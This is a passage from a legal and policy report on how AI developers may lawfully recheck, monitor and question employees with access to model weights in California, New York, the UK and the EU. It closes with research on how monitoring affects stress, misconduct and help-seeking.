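The employer must give the employee a separate written disclosure stating the purpose of the report, the agency's name and contact details, and the nature and scope of the investigation. It must also offer a box the employee can tick to receive a copy. According to SHRM, a professional association for personnel managers, the employer must send that copy within three business days of receiving the report. Employees can therefore see what the agency found even if the company takes no action.

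The right to a copy of the report is a problem for checks on foreign influence. Just Security quotes Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, who told a Senate committee that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with a job candidate. The article suggests that Congress override parts of the California law for a few sensitive AI jobs. For a yearly search of court records, the right to a copy does little harm, since the employee already knows whether she has been convicted of a crime.

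Whether ICRAA allows standing consent is unsettled. The relevant paragraph, as reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 1786.16*, begins "If, at any time, an investigative consumer report is sought". SHRM takes this to mean an employer needs new consent for each report, and Verified First, a vendor, tells customers in its guide *Ongoing Background Checks in California* that the state does not recognise evergreen clauses. The requirement to describe each investigation supports their reading, because an employer can hardly describe the scope of a search, or even name the agency, years ahead.

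But the same law requires the disclosure "at any time before" the report, the phrase that persuaded the court in Kelchner's case. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1008* (2019) included a finding that the law was "ambiguous" on this point. The original bill would have let every employer obtain one consent for repeated reports. Amendments in August 2019 narrowed it to ride-hailing companies, and California Legislature records show that it failed in February 2020. The section has not changed since 2010, according to Counsel Stack's *Cal. Civil Code*.

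Mistakes cost employers much more under ICRAA than under the federal act. Outside class actions, an employee can claim her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater. If everyone in a group of 40 sued individually and won, the total would be at least $400,000 plus legal fees. Rechecks can create this liability. In *Connor v. First Student*, a company that had taken over a school bus operator ran background checks on the drivers it inherited. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the company had to follow ICRAA, even though another state law on credit reports also covered some of the information. HR Dive reported that the company had failed to notify the drivers properly or obtain their consent.

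California law still partly applies when an employer does the searches itself. An employer that collects public records about an employee, such as convictions and court judgments, generally has to give her a copy within seven days unless she has waived that right. Like federal law, California law makes an exception for suspected misconduct, and its disclosure and consent rules do not apply to a report that an employer obtains for that reason (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

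### Credit checks on people with access to secrets

California Labor Code section 1024.5 forbids employers to use credit reports on applicants or employees, with eight exceptions. Some have nothing to do with AI companies, such as jobs in the state's justice department or in law enforcement. The others cover:

- managers who qualify as executives under the state's wage rules
- jobs for which another law requires the information
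- jobs with regular access to a person's bank or card details, Social Security number and date of birth together
- people who can sign for the employer's accounts, move its money or make financial contracts for it
- jobs with access to confidential or proprietary information, including trade secrets
- jobs with regular access to $10,000 or more in cash

The exception for confidential information fits model weights well. The information must be valuable because others do not have it, and the employer must make reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Unreleased weights on restricted servers should easily qualify, but published weights would not. The exception also depends on what the job involves, so it would not justify checking the whole company. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) says that the employer must identify in its notice which exception it is relying on.

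Developers with staff elsewhere face similar laws. New York City has restricted employers' use of credit history since 2015, and New York State adopted a law along the same lines that took effect in April 2026. Illinois has had one since 2011. All of them make some exception for trade secrets:

| Place | Credit rechecks of people with weight access | Convictions of existing staff |
|---|---|---|
| California | Legal if the job involves access to trade secrets or similar information | Individual assessment and at least five business days to respond, at least when a new policy prompts the review |
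| New York City | Legal for non-clerical jobs with regular access to trade secrets, and for jobs that include changing digital security systems | Employer must show a direct link to the job or an unreasonable risk, and allow five business days to respond |
| New York State | Similar exceptions to the city's | The main state protection covers convictions from before the job, not later ones |
| Illinois | Legal if the job involves access to trade secrets | Employer must show a substantial link to the job or an unreasonable risk, and allow five business days to respond |

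The wording matters for infrastructure administrators who can grant themselves access to the weights. New York's exception for people who can change security systems describes them almost exactly. In California and Illinois, the employer would have to argue that being able to grant oneself access counts as having it. That argument seems reasonable, but a company would be wise to record why each administrator is on the list.

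### Criminal records of existing staff

Under the US government's continuous vetting, an arrest is a reason to look further, but California employers have much less freedom to act on one. The state's Labor Code bars them from seeking or using a record of an arrest that did not lead to a conviction, though they may ask about an arrest while the person is awaiting trial. If police arrested the engineer for drunk driving, her company could ask about the case while it was pending, but would have to disregard the arrest if prosecutors dropped the case.

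California's main law on convictions is the Fair Chance Act of 2018, which stops employers from asking about them before making a job offer. After the offer, an employer that wants to act on a conviction must consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the job. It must send a preliminary notice with a copy of the report and allow at least five business days for a reply, plus another five if the person disputes the record and needs time to gather evidence. It then sends a final decision, with information on how to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department.

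The act refers to applicants, but state regulations revised in 2023 define "applicant" to include an existing employee whose criminal history the employer reviews because of a change in ownership, management, policy or practice. A developer that starts yearly rechecks has changed its policy, so its first round would fall under the act. The regulations do not make clear whether the act still applies to later rounds, when the policy is no longer new. San Francisco's own Fair Chance Ordinance also covers existing employees. It bars employers from considering most convictions more than seven years old and gives people seven days to respond.

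### Discrimination claims

Even an employer that follows all these steps can face a discrimination claim. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Since 1971, courts have applied it not only to deliberate discrimination but also to neutral rules that disproportionately harm one group, known as disparate impact. Criminal and credit checks can have this effect because arrests, convictions and poor credit are more common in some racial groups than in others.

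In a disparate-impact case, the employee must first show that a particular practice caused the unequal result. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the employee can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm to the affected group.

The federal government has largely turned against such claims. In June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that its guidelines were unconstitutional. The office's opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, treats background checks as "presumptively job-related" and would hold employers liable only for irrational or arbitrary practices. On 28 October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on arrest and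 conviction records, effective immediately. It was also close to withdrawing its older guidelines on how employers select staff, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The opinion gives employers only limited protection. *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a guide from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Employees can still sue on their own, and state-law claims remain available, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). California's Civil Rights Department can bring cases regardless of what the EEOC does.

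Such claims would be hard to prove with statistics for a small group. Suppose ten of 40 people with weight access belong to one ethnic group, and two people lose their access after a recheck. Even if both belong to that group, chance alone would produce that result about 6% of the time (10/40 × 9/39). A developer runs a much bigger risk if it rechecks only its foreign-born staff or reads their reports more harshly, because that would be deliberate discrimination by national origin, which the June opinion does not excuse. The company avoids this problem if it selects people by their access to weights and judges them all by the same criteria.

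### Why employers cannot simply use Rap Back

Many of these difficulties arise because employers buy records that private vendors have gathered from courts and jails. The FBI's Rap Back service would be more reliable because it uses fingerprints, but ordinary employers cannot enrol their staff in it.

The FBI holds these records for law enforcement and releases them for job checks only where a law authorises it. Congress has passed such laws for some industries, including banks, securities firms and nuclear operators. States can authorise checks for other occupations, such as teaching and child care, through laws that the US Attorney General must approve. In those cases the results usually go to a public agency, which decides whether the person is fit for the job. No comparable law covers AI developers. An employee's consent is not enough, because the FBI needs legal authority to release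 the record.

In California, it is a misdemeanour for a company to ask an employee for a copy of a state criminal record that the employee obtained by requesting their own record.

Vendors sell services that resemble Rap Back and continuously search court or jail records. These services depend on matching names and other details. A California appeals court made this harder in 2021 when it ruled that a county court could not let the public search its online index by date of birth or driving licence number. A vendor that finds a common name may therefore need a clerk or another record to confirm who the defendant is.

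### A San Francisco developer with 40 people

Suppose a developer in San Francisco wants to check the criminal and credit records of 40 people with weight access once a year. All of them work in California. It can probably do so lawfully if it takes these steps:

1. It lists the 40 by their current permissions and records why each job involves access to trade secrets. Anyone who loses access comes off the list before the next round.
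2. It writes down what it will look for, such as fraud convictions, computer crimes and serious unpaid debt, and applies the same criteria to all 40.
3. It gives each person a federal disclosure that stands alone, with a place to sign. In separate documents, it gives them the ICRAA disclosure and a credit notice naming the trade-secrets exception.
4. It repeats the California paperwork and collects new signatures every year. It certifies to the agency that it has done all this, and then orders the reports.
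5. It sends a copy within three business days to everyone who asked for one.
6. A reviewer confirms that each entry belongs to the right person, disregards arrests that the law puts off limits, and asks the employee for an explanation where one might help.
7. If the company is considering action, it sends the report, the summary of rights and a preliminary notice with its reasons. Allowing ten business days for a reply would cover the usual state and city periods with some room to spare.
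8. It considers the reply, records its assessment and sends the final notices. It can then restore, limit or remove the person's access.

Collecting 40 signatures a year takes almost no effort, so this company has little reason to risk relying on standing consent. It would also have few cases to review. At the government's recent rate of four or five new alerts a year per hundred enrolled people, a group of 40 would produce about two a year, and a private search would probably produce fewer because it covers fewer records.

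A yearly check would leave new entries unseen for six months on average. If the engineer with gambling debts were one of the 40 and her recheck fell every January, the company would discover her missed July payment about five months after it first appeared on her credit file. A monitoring service could alert the company sooner, but the question of standing consent would then be hard to avoid, because the company can't ask for a signature before an unexpected alert. Verified First offers a special authorisation form for monitoring in California but warns that the area has "no easy answers". A cautious developer could run the searches every three months with new consent each time. That would cut the average wait to about six weeks but require 160 signatures a year.

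The law is also unclear on whether the company could dismiss one of the 40 for refusing to sign. Kelchner's case suggests that federal law would allow it, but California law might not. The state's constitution protects privacy against private employers as well as the government, and a court would weigh the intrusion against the company's reasons for it. Moving the employee to work that does not need the weights, at the same pay, would be easier to defend than dismissal and would also remove the access that made the check necessary.

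## What employers may monitor and ask after hiring

Purchased background reports contain only what courts, lenders and police have recorded. To learn anything else, an employer has to monitor staff or ask them questions. US law gives employers the most freedom to log activity on their own systems and read public social-media posts. Monitoring messages on company accounts is slightly more restricted, and asking about foreign contacts and money is more restricted still. Acting on lawful conduct outside work carries more legal risk, and the strictest limits apply to personal accounts and health. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors.

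### Logs and messages on company systems

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 makes it a federal crime to intercept other people's communications. Interception means acquiring the contents of a message, which the U.S. Code defines as its "substance, purport, or meaning". A log showing that an engineer copied a weight file to another server doesn't capture the contents of any message, so it raises little difficulty under the act. Such logs would also be the most important records in a theft.

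To capture an employee's messages as she sends them, the company needs an exception to the federal ban on intercepting communications, and the simplest is consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Exceptions to the Prohibitions* explains that under federal law one party's consent is enough, and that it can be express or implied. A signed policy that describes the monitoring is much safer than arguing later that employees knew about it.

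The business exception covers equipment used in the ordinary course of business. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Privacy* (2012), the employer must have a legitimate business reason and monitor routinely, and some federal courts also require it to tell employees. In one case described in *Miscellaneous Privacy Protections*, a chapter in a legal handbook, an alarm company that recorded all its calls around the clock did not break the law. In another, the exception did not protect a woman who had recorded a man's calls to check on a funeral business and on his possible affairs. A developer that monitors every account with weight access in the same way is closer to the alarm company. Violating the act can lead to up to five years in prison, and an organisation can be fined up to $500,000.

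Another part of the act covers stored messages. It lets an employer review email on its own server, as SHRM notes.

California is stricter about live conversations, because everyone on a confidential call must agree to a recording. An engineer's signed consent does not cover a supplier she is talking to, so the company has to tell the supplier too.

New York requires private employers that monitor email, calls or internet use to tell new staff in writing when hiring them, get their acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it, according to the statute text in Public.Law's *N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 52-C*. The employment law firm Littler says the duty to collect acknowledgements began in May 2022 and applies only to new hires. A careful company would also ask staff who joined earlier to sign. The law exempts spam filters that don't target particular people, but probably not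 software that links suspicious transfers to a named engineer. Fines are low, rising from $500 for a first offence to $3,000 for a third, but complying costs even less.

### California's rules on employee data and software scores

The California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, has covered employees, job applicants and contractors since January 2023. It applies to most for-profit companies with annual revenue above about $26.6 million, which includes any large AI developer. These companies must tell staff what data they collect and why, and collect only what they need. Staff can ask to see, correct or delete their data, with exceptions for purposes such as security.

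Since 1 January 2026, new regulations under the act have required companies to write a risk assessment before starting certain kinds of monitoring, weighing the benefits against the harm to employees' privacy. Argento and Tran-Nguyen's *California Risk Assessments* lists among these the use of software to infer a person's behaviour or performance, and the reading of messages from personal accounts during a security investigation. *California Finalizes Pivotal CCPA Regulations on AI Cyber Audits and Risk Governance* also includes inferring someone's economic situation by systematically observing them at work. A tool for spotting money trouble from an engineer's browsing would therefore need an assessment. Most information from background checks is exempt.

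The regulations also cover software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in decisions such as dismissal, demotion or the assignment of work, according to Argento, Gordon and Ray in *California's Long-Awaited Final Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Create New Compliance Challenges*. If a monitoring tool gave an engineer a risk score of 94 out of 100 and the company suspended her automatically, the company would need to have explained the system to her beforehand. It would also have to tell her how the software reached its result, except for details that would compromise security, and let her either opt out or appeal to a human reviewer.

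The company can avoid these duties by giving the decision to an analyst who understands the score, examines it with the other evidence and has the power to overrule it. An analyst who approves every suspension the software suggests would not be enough.

California added two more laws on 30 September 2026 (Johnson, *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, 2026). The first, whose text is on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 947*, 2026), forbids employers to discipline or dismiss anyone based on software alone. If they rely mainly on software, a person must corroborate the result with other evidence or the underlying data, and the employee must get written notice. The law excludes firewalls and tools that manage identity and access, so it probably doesn't cover an automatic lock after a strange login, but it probably does cover an anomaly score that leads to a dismissal.

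The second law bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems (text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883*, 2026). In California, it will be illegal for a security team worried about grievances to use software that searches staff chat for resentment, though a manager can still notice that someone is angry and ask why.

Both laws include an exception where federal defence rules or contracts make the tool reasonably necessary. The exception applies only to the work those rules or contracts cover, so one Pentagon contract would not exempt a developer's whole staff.

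| Date | What California requires |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Risk assessment before any new monitoring of the kinds listed in the regulations |
| 1 January 2027 | Notice, access and appeal rights for automated decisions; ban on AI that infers emotions |
| 1 July 2027 | Human corroboration of software-led discipline and dismissal |
| 31 December 2027 | Risk assessments finished for monitoring that began before 2026 |
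| 1 April 2028 | Summary of the assessments sent to the state's privacy agency |

The CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) confirms the 2028 date. Since October 2025, separate civil-rights rules have required employers to keep records of automated employment decisions for four years, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

### Personal accounts, phones and public posts

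A company has no right to open an engineer's private email account just because she saved the password on her work laptop. SHRM warns that doing so can break the federal law on stored messages.

California and New York also forbid employers from asking for the password to a personal social-media account or making an employee open the account in front of them. California allows an employer to request social-media content that it reasonably believes is relevant to a misconduct investigation, but that would not justify inspecting everyone's accounts each year. New York lets employers use information that is public or that someone voluntarily shares with them.

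An employer generally needs permission to search an employee's own phone. It can require work software on a personal phone used for work, but may then collect family photographs and medical messages along with company data. A developer can avoid most of these problems by issuing its own devices and keeping personal ones away from any system that holds model weights.

Employers can easily read employees' public posts lawfully, but using them well is harder. An engineer's profile may reveal that she is pregnant, religious or politically active, and if she loses her access a week later, the company will have to show that none of this influenced the decision. One solution is to have someone with no say over access do the search and pass on only the facts that meet written criteria, such as an undisclosed job with a competitor.

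### Debts and lawful conduct outside work

New York protects off-duty conduct including lawful recreation, the use of legal products and some political activity, such as campaigning for a candidate. An employer may still act if the activity creates a material conflict of interest involving its trade secrets or other business interests. Several courts have decided that "recreation" does not include romantic relationships, so the law would probably not stop a company from asking an employee about a partner who works for a rival.

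California's statute on lawful off-duty conduct sounds broader, but courts there have held that it mainly gives employees a way to recover lost wages and creates few new rights. The state's rules on political activity are stronger. A developer in San Francisco would take a serious legal risk by removing a researcher's access because she had joined a protest against advanced AI, but it could act if she had told friends she planned to copy model weights.

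The company should base any decision about the engineer with gambling debts on the debts and how she is handling them, not on the betting. Lawful betting might count as recreation under New York's statute, but the statute covers only unpaid activities, so her winnings complicate the argument.

Employers can generally ask an employee to report serious debt, but New York City's restrictions on credit history also cover information the employee provides directly, such as late payments and debts in collection. The city's trade-secrets exception should permit the question for people with regular access to model weights, but probably not for the whole company.

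Federal law also limits what the company can do with the answer. A private employer may not fire someone solely because she has gone bankrupt. Nor may it fire her because a court has ordered it to deduct money from her wages for a single debt. Such an order goes to payroll, so the company may learn of a lawsuit without searching any records. If payroll will share this information with the security office, the company should tell staff beforehand.

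### A question about depression

The Americans with Disabilities Act limits the health questions an employer may ask current employees, whether or not they have a disability. An employer may ask a question likely to reveal a disability only if it is "job-related and consistent with business necessity". Under 2000 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, this usually means the employer has objective evidence for a reasonable belief that a particular employee's medical condition will stop her from doing the essential parts of her job or make her a direct threat. A direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm to somebody's health or safety that the employer cannot reduce enough by adjusting the job.

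Suppose a developer sends a yearly form to the 40 people who can reach its weights and asks whether they have ever had treatment for depression. The question fails the test because the company has no evidence about any of the 40, and most people with depression do their jobs well. The fear that a recruiter might exploit an unhappy employee does not justify the question either, because stealing files is not in itself a threat to health or safety. A developer might argue that a stolen model could eventually kill people, but that would stretch the test far beyond the individual risk it describes.

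Suppose an administrator has twice left a storage server open and tells her manager that new medication makes it hard to concentrate. This gives the company objective evidence, so it can ask whether her condition or treatment affects her ability to administer servers safely. It may ask for a doctor's opinion on that point, but it can't demand her full psychiatric history. The answers belong in a separate confidential medical file, and the security office needs to know only which tasks she can safely do.

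Managers may still ask a tired colleague whether everything is all right. They can also act on conduct without asking about its cause, for example by pausing an administrator's permissions after the administrator leaves a second server open.

The Americans with Disabilities Act limits how far a private company can copy government vetting. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Private SF-86" for staff at every level, modelled on the questionnaire the US government uses for security clearances. The government's form includes questions about mental health, and a private developer that repeated them at each rescreening would probably violate the act.

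### Employees who organise or report dangers

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, even without a union. If a group of researchers uses a chat channel to complain about long hours, or about the monitoring itself, the company may not punish them for it. It also may not spy on the group or give the impression of spying. Ordinary logs that cover everyone are usually allowed, but starting to search them for the word "union" would not be. SHRM warns that extra surveillance during a union campaign is likely to lead to a legal complaint unless the employer can point to a security problem, such as a rise in break-ins.

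The act does not cover supervisors, managers or independent contractors, so some of the people with the most access have no protection under it. It also may not cover a researcher whose only complaint is that a model endangers the public, because that complaint isn't clearly about working conditions.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses some of these complaints. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The act defines a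 catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 may not cover an engineer who only keeps the servers running. California's general whistleblower law still protects her if she reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. SB 53 does not protect giving documents to a newspaper.

Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also run an anonymous reporting channel. Activity monitoring could reveal who used it, because a log of who opened the reporting page at 16:05 may be enough to identify the author of a report sent at 16:20. The company should keep that page out of its logs or have an outside body host it.

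A company also risks a retaliation claim if its security office suspends a safety researcher's access a week after she contacts the Attorney General. Once she shows that her report contributed to the decision, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have suspended her access anyway. This is much easier to prove if the suspension followed a recheck done on a fixed schedule with written criteria than if someone ordered a recheck for her alone.

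### Reporting foreign contacts and travel

No general US law stops a private employer from asking staff about foreign contacts. Thiergart and colleagues would require staff to report these contacts starting at the third of their five sensitivity levels, where they would also limit second jobs, and would add notice of travel at the fourth. The main legal risk is discrimination by national origin. Federal law also bars employers from making some decisions based on citizenship, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them.

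To reduce this danger, a company could put the same questions to everyone with weight access and ask only about events that matter to security:

- Has anyone outside the company asked you for non-public information about our models or security?
- Has a foreign government, or somebody who may act for one, offered you money, work or travel, or put pressure on you or your family?
- Do you have a job, investment or advisory role outside the company, or an offer of one?
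- Which countries will you visit, and will you take a work device?

The third question would have required Linwei Ding to disclose the Chinese start-up's job offer. He might have lied, but the company could then have acted on the false answer without first proving theft.

By contrast, a form that asks only staff born in China to list their relatives there would very likely be illegal. An employer would also very likely break the law by investigating a Chinese-American engineer's trip to Beijing while ignoring a British colleague's.

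A rule that makes all privileged staff report travel to a short list of countries is harder to judge. It applies to everyone, but its burden falls mostly on those with family in the listed countries. The company should be able to explain why each country is on the list, and a report should normally lead to a briefing and a clean laptop, with no loss of access. Asking about all foreign travel removes the need for a list but produces many more reports about ordinary holidays.

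The US government's rule on self-reporting also covers close personal relationships with foreign nationals. A private developer would be wise not to require this. Many of its staff are foreign nationals, so they would have to report most of their families and friends, and California's constitutional right to privacy would give them strong grounds to object. The company could instead ask about a relationship only when the other person seeks information, or works for a foreign government or a competitor.

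The rule also needs an exception for lawful reports to foreign regulators. Otherwise an engineer who reported a violation to the European Commission's AI Office would also have to tell her employer's security office.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

American employers rely heavily on consent, both to obtain background reports and to read messages. In Britain and the EU, consent is usually the weakest legal basis an employer could choose. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in amended form after leaving the EU, requires consent to be freely given, and an employee who fears for her job can seldom refuse freely. She can also withdraw consent at any time, so a programme that depended on it would have to stop monitoring anyone who did.

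Employers usually justify monitoring by their "legitimate interests". They must identify a real interest, show that the monitoring is necessary for it, and check that employees' rights do not outweigh it. Protecting model weights is plainly a real interest, so most arguments will be about necessity. In February 2024 Britain's data protection regulator ordered Serco Leisure to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 staff, because cards would have worked. By the same reasoning, a developer could much more easily justify keeping detailed logs on the servers that hold weights than taking screenshots of every employee's laptop.

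An employer needs a written impact assessment before starting high-risk monitoring. The assessment overlaps substantially with California's risk assessment, and Argento and Tran-Nguyen note that the employer can reuse the work.

European employees keep some privacy even on company accounts. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had read an engineer's messages to his brother and fiancée on an account he had set up for work, and dismissed him for personal use. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy because they had not properly examined whether the company had warned him about the monitoring, how far it went, or whether a milder method would have worked. Britain is also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which the court applied.

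Keeping notes on employees' private lives is especially risky. In 2020 Hamburg's data protection authority fined the clothing company H&M €35.3 million because managers at a service centre in Nuremberg had recorded details of staff's illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs, some of which they had learned in casual conversation. A security office that kept a file of colleagues' impressions of the engineer with gambling debts could end up with similar records.

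Criminal records are harder to recheck in Europe than in the United States. The GDPR allows employers to process conviction data only under official control or where the law specifically authorises it, and few national laws would authorise a yearly search of AI engineers. In Britain, an employer that meets the conditions in the Data Protection Act 2018 can ask for a basic certificate, which lists convictions that are not yet "spent" (old enough for the law to disregard). Fuller certificates are only for listed occupations such as teaching, and AI engineering isn't listed.

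The EU's AI Act has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban is narrower than California's in one way, because it covers only systems that use biometric data such as faces and voices. It doesn't cover software that scans written messages for anger, though the GDPR still applies.

Some countries also require employers to consult staff representatives or get their agreement. German companies with a works council, an elected body that represents employees, need its agreement before they introduce technology capable of monitoring behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. French employers must consult their equivalent body but do not need its approval. An AI developer could therefore need months to introduce a monitoring tool in its Munich office, even if its San Francisco office started using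 the tool in a day.

### Ten measures in four places

In the table, "generally allowed" means a private employer needs little more than a clear notice to staff. "With conditions" means it also needs, for example, a written assessment, a link to the person's role or a signature for each check. The entries assume a developer with no government contract that changes the rules. The rules also vary between EU countries.

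| Measure | California | New York | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log access to weights and file transfers | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | With conditions | With conditions |
| Read stored messages on company accounts | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | With conditions | With conditions |
| Read public social-media posts | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | With conditions | With conditions |
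| Demand the password to a personal account | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred |
| Make staff with weight access report serious debt | With conditions | With conditions | With conditions | With conditions |
| Recheck criminal records every year | With conditions | With conditions | With conditions | Generally barred |
| Ask all staff whether they have had depression | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred |
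| Ask everyone with weight access about foreign contacts | With conditions | With conditions | With conditions | With conditions |
| Ask only staff of one nationality about foreign contacts | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred | Generally barred |
| Use AI to infer emotions from faces or voices | Generally barred from January 2027 | With conditions | With conditions | Generally barred |

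## What monitoring does to trust, help-seeking and research culture

Lawful checks on staff can still leave a company less secure if employees react badly to them. Critics warn that loyal employees may come to resent monitoring and behave worse, that people in trouble may hide their problems, and that researchers may avoid foreign colleagues or stop criticising their employer. There is evidence for each of these harms, but almost none of it comes from AI companies.

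### Stress, satisfaction and rule-breaking

Psychologists have studied electronic monitoring at work since the 1980s. Ravid, White and colleagues (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, pooled 73 samples covering 17,512 people. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance*, pooled 70 samples, probably including many of the same ones. Both give their results as correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship:

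| Outcome when an employer monitors staff | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | +0.19 (21 samples) | +0.11 (34 samples) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (11 samples), could be zero | −0.10 (16 samples) |
| Performance | +0.05 (37 samples), could be zero | −0.01 (32 samples), could be zero |
| Rule-breaking and similar misconduct | No separate result | +0.09 (11 samples) |

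These effects are small. Suppose an employer monitors half its staff and the correlation between monitoring and stress is 0.11. A randomly chosen monitored employee will be more stressed than a randomly chosen unmonitored one about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if monitoring made no difference.

Ravid and colleagues found a modest improvement (+0.11) in how well people did their core tasks. But they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance in an expanded analysis of 94 samples, published in 2023.

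The most awkward finding for a security office is that monitoring may increase the misconduct it is supposed to reduce. Chase Thiel, a management researcher at the University of Wyoming, told BRINK News that monitored employees misbehave more because they lose their sense of agency. A survey alone could not show that monitoring causes misconduct, since employers may monitor more closely where staff already misbehave. But Thiel and his colleagues also ran an experiment with about 200 US workers, and those told they were under surveillance cheated more on a task. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

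How an employer monitors people also matters. In the 2020 analysis, staff had better attitudes to their work when the employer was open about the monitoring (+0.24) and worse attitudes when the monitoring was more invasive (−0.17). Giving people some control over the monitoring made it seem fairer (+0.26). Monitoring for safety or administration went with slightly better attitudes (+0.05, from only three samples), and monitoring to judge performance went with worse ones (−0.20). Stress rose for every purpose the researchers could test. Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes, but satisfaction fell much more where the system gave workers feedback (−0.31) or the employer set performance targets (−0.25).

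Glavin, Bierman and Schieman (2024) surveyed about 3,500 Canadian workers on how closely their employers watched them. Those who felt more closely watched tended to report more pressure, less autonomy and more invasion of privacy, which were in turn associated with greater distress and lower job satisfaction.

### From call centres to people who guard model weights

These studies are mostly about tracking performance. Siegel and colleagues note that the field research was concentrated in call centres, and half of their studies date from 2009 or earlier. A call-centre worker may see her score on a screen all day, while an engineer whose employer searches court records every January would notice little more than a form to sign. Since feedback and targets were associated with the largest falls in satisfaction, routine record checks may do less harm than performance tracking.

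Other differences point the opposite way. A bad security finding could end someone's career, a more serious consequence than the bonus a call-centre worker might lose over a bad score. Questions about debts and foreign contacts are also more personal than a count of calls, and invasive monitoring had worse effects. Logging on the servers that hold weights is probably the least troublesome measure, because engineers already expect logs there and need them to fix faults.

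Security monitoring isn't meant to improve performance, so the lack of any gain is no argument against it. The small rise in misconduct is more relevant, but it mostly concerns things like slacking and wasting an employer's resources. Theft of model weights is far too rare for such studies to measure, so they can't rule out that monitoring deters thieves while making everyone else slightly less cooperative. Reduced cooperation would still matter for security if resentful staff began to share passwords or ignore a colleague's odd behaviour.

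*Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence* argues that employers cannot keep tightening controls without eventually losing their staff's goodwill, and recommends adding practices that make staff feel supported. The direct evidence is limited. In Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017), organisations where staff felt better supported had less insider misbehaviour on computer systems. But only 23 of about 90 organisations responded, and those with fewer incidents may just be more pleasant places to work. Support costs little compared with the loss of a model to theft, so a company could reasonably offer it despite the limited evidence, but it has no grounds for relaxing other controls in exchange.

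### Avoiding care for fear of losing a clearance

The best evidence that people hide problems from an employer that vets them comes from mental-health care. Hoge and colleagues (2004) surveyed US soldiers and Marines who had fought in Iraq or Afghanistan. Half of those who screened positive for a mental disorder said that seeking care would harm their careers. In a large Defense Department survey in 2018, about a third of all service members thought so.

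Those questions were about careers in general, but the contractor Leidos surveyed people applying for security clearances. ClearanceJobs reported that 48% of them thought a current mental-health problem would hurt an applicant's case. Although 80% said the process should treat seeking care as a good sign, only 62% believed investigators and adjudicators treated it that way.

These surveys measure what people fear, and some people who are afraid will still seek help. A survey of pilots came closer to measuring behaviour. US pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and Hoffman and colleagues (2022) asked 3,765 of them whether they had ever avoided health care for fear of losing it. About 56% said they had, and 27% had withheld or misrepresented information on a medical questionnaire. Pilots with complaints may have been more likely to answer, but even if the true share who avoided care were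 half as large, it would be more than one in four.

Official figures suggest that clearance holders have much less to fear than they think. DCSA (2024) reported that only 1,165 people had lost eligibility or failed to gain it because of psychological concerns combined with other concerns, and none solely because they sought care. According to the Department of War's *Get the Facts About Mental Health and Security Clearances*, DCSA reviewed more than 7.7 million cases from 2013 to 2023, so the 1,165 made up about 0.015% of all cases. The page wrongly describes this figure as a share of denials and revocations.

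The figure is reassuring, but someone with depression would most want to know what share of people who reported a condition then lost their clearance. That share must be higher, because most of the 7.7 million cases presumably involved no psychological concern. The count also excludes people who kept their clearance but lost an assignment while they waited for a decision.

Treatment can also carry some risk under the rules. DCSA says that the disqualifying problem was generally a failure to follow medical advice or to seek care that was clearly needed. A person who sees a psychiatrist and then refuses the recommended drug may therefore have a problem on record that she would have avoided by not going. Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit*, say that investigators typically ask a therapist only to confirm that a patient is stable, reliable and no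 security risk. But DCSA warns that they may also ask for a summary or copies of medical records, or for an independent evaluation, and a nervous employee will probably remember that warning.

### Three versions of the mental-health question

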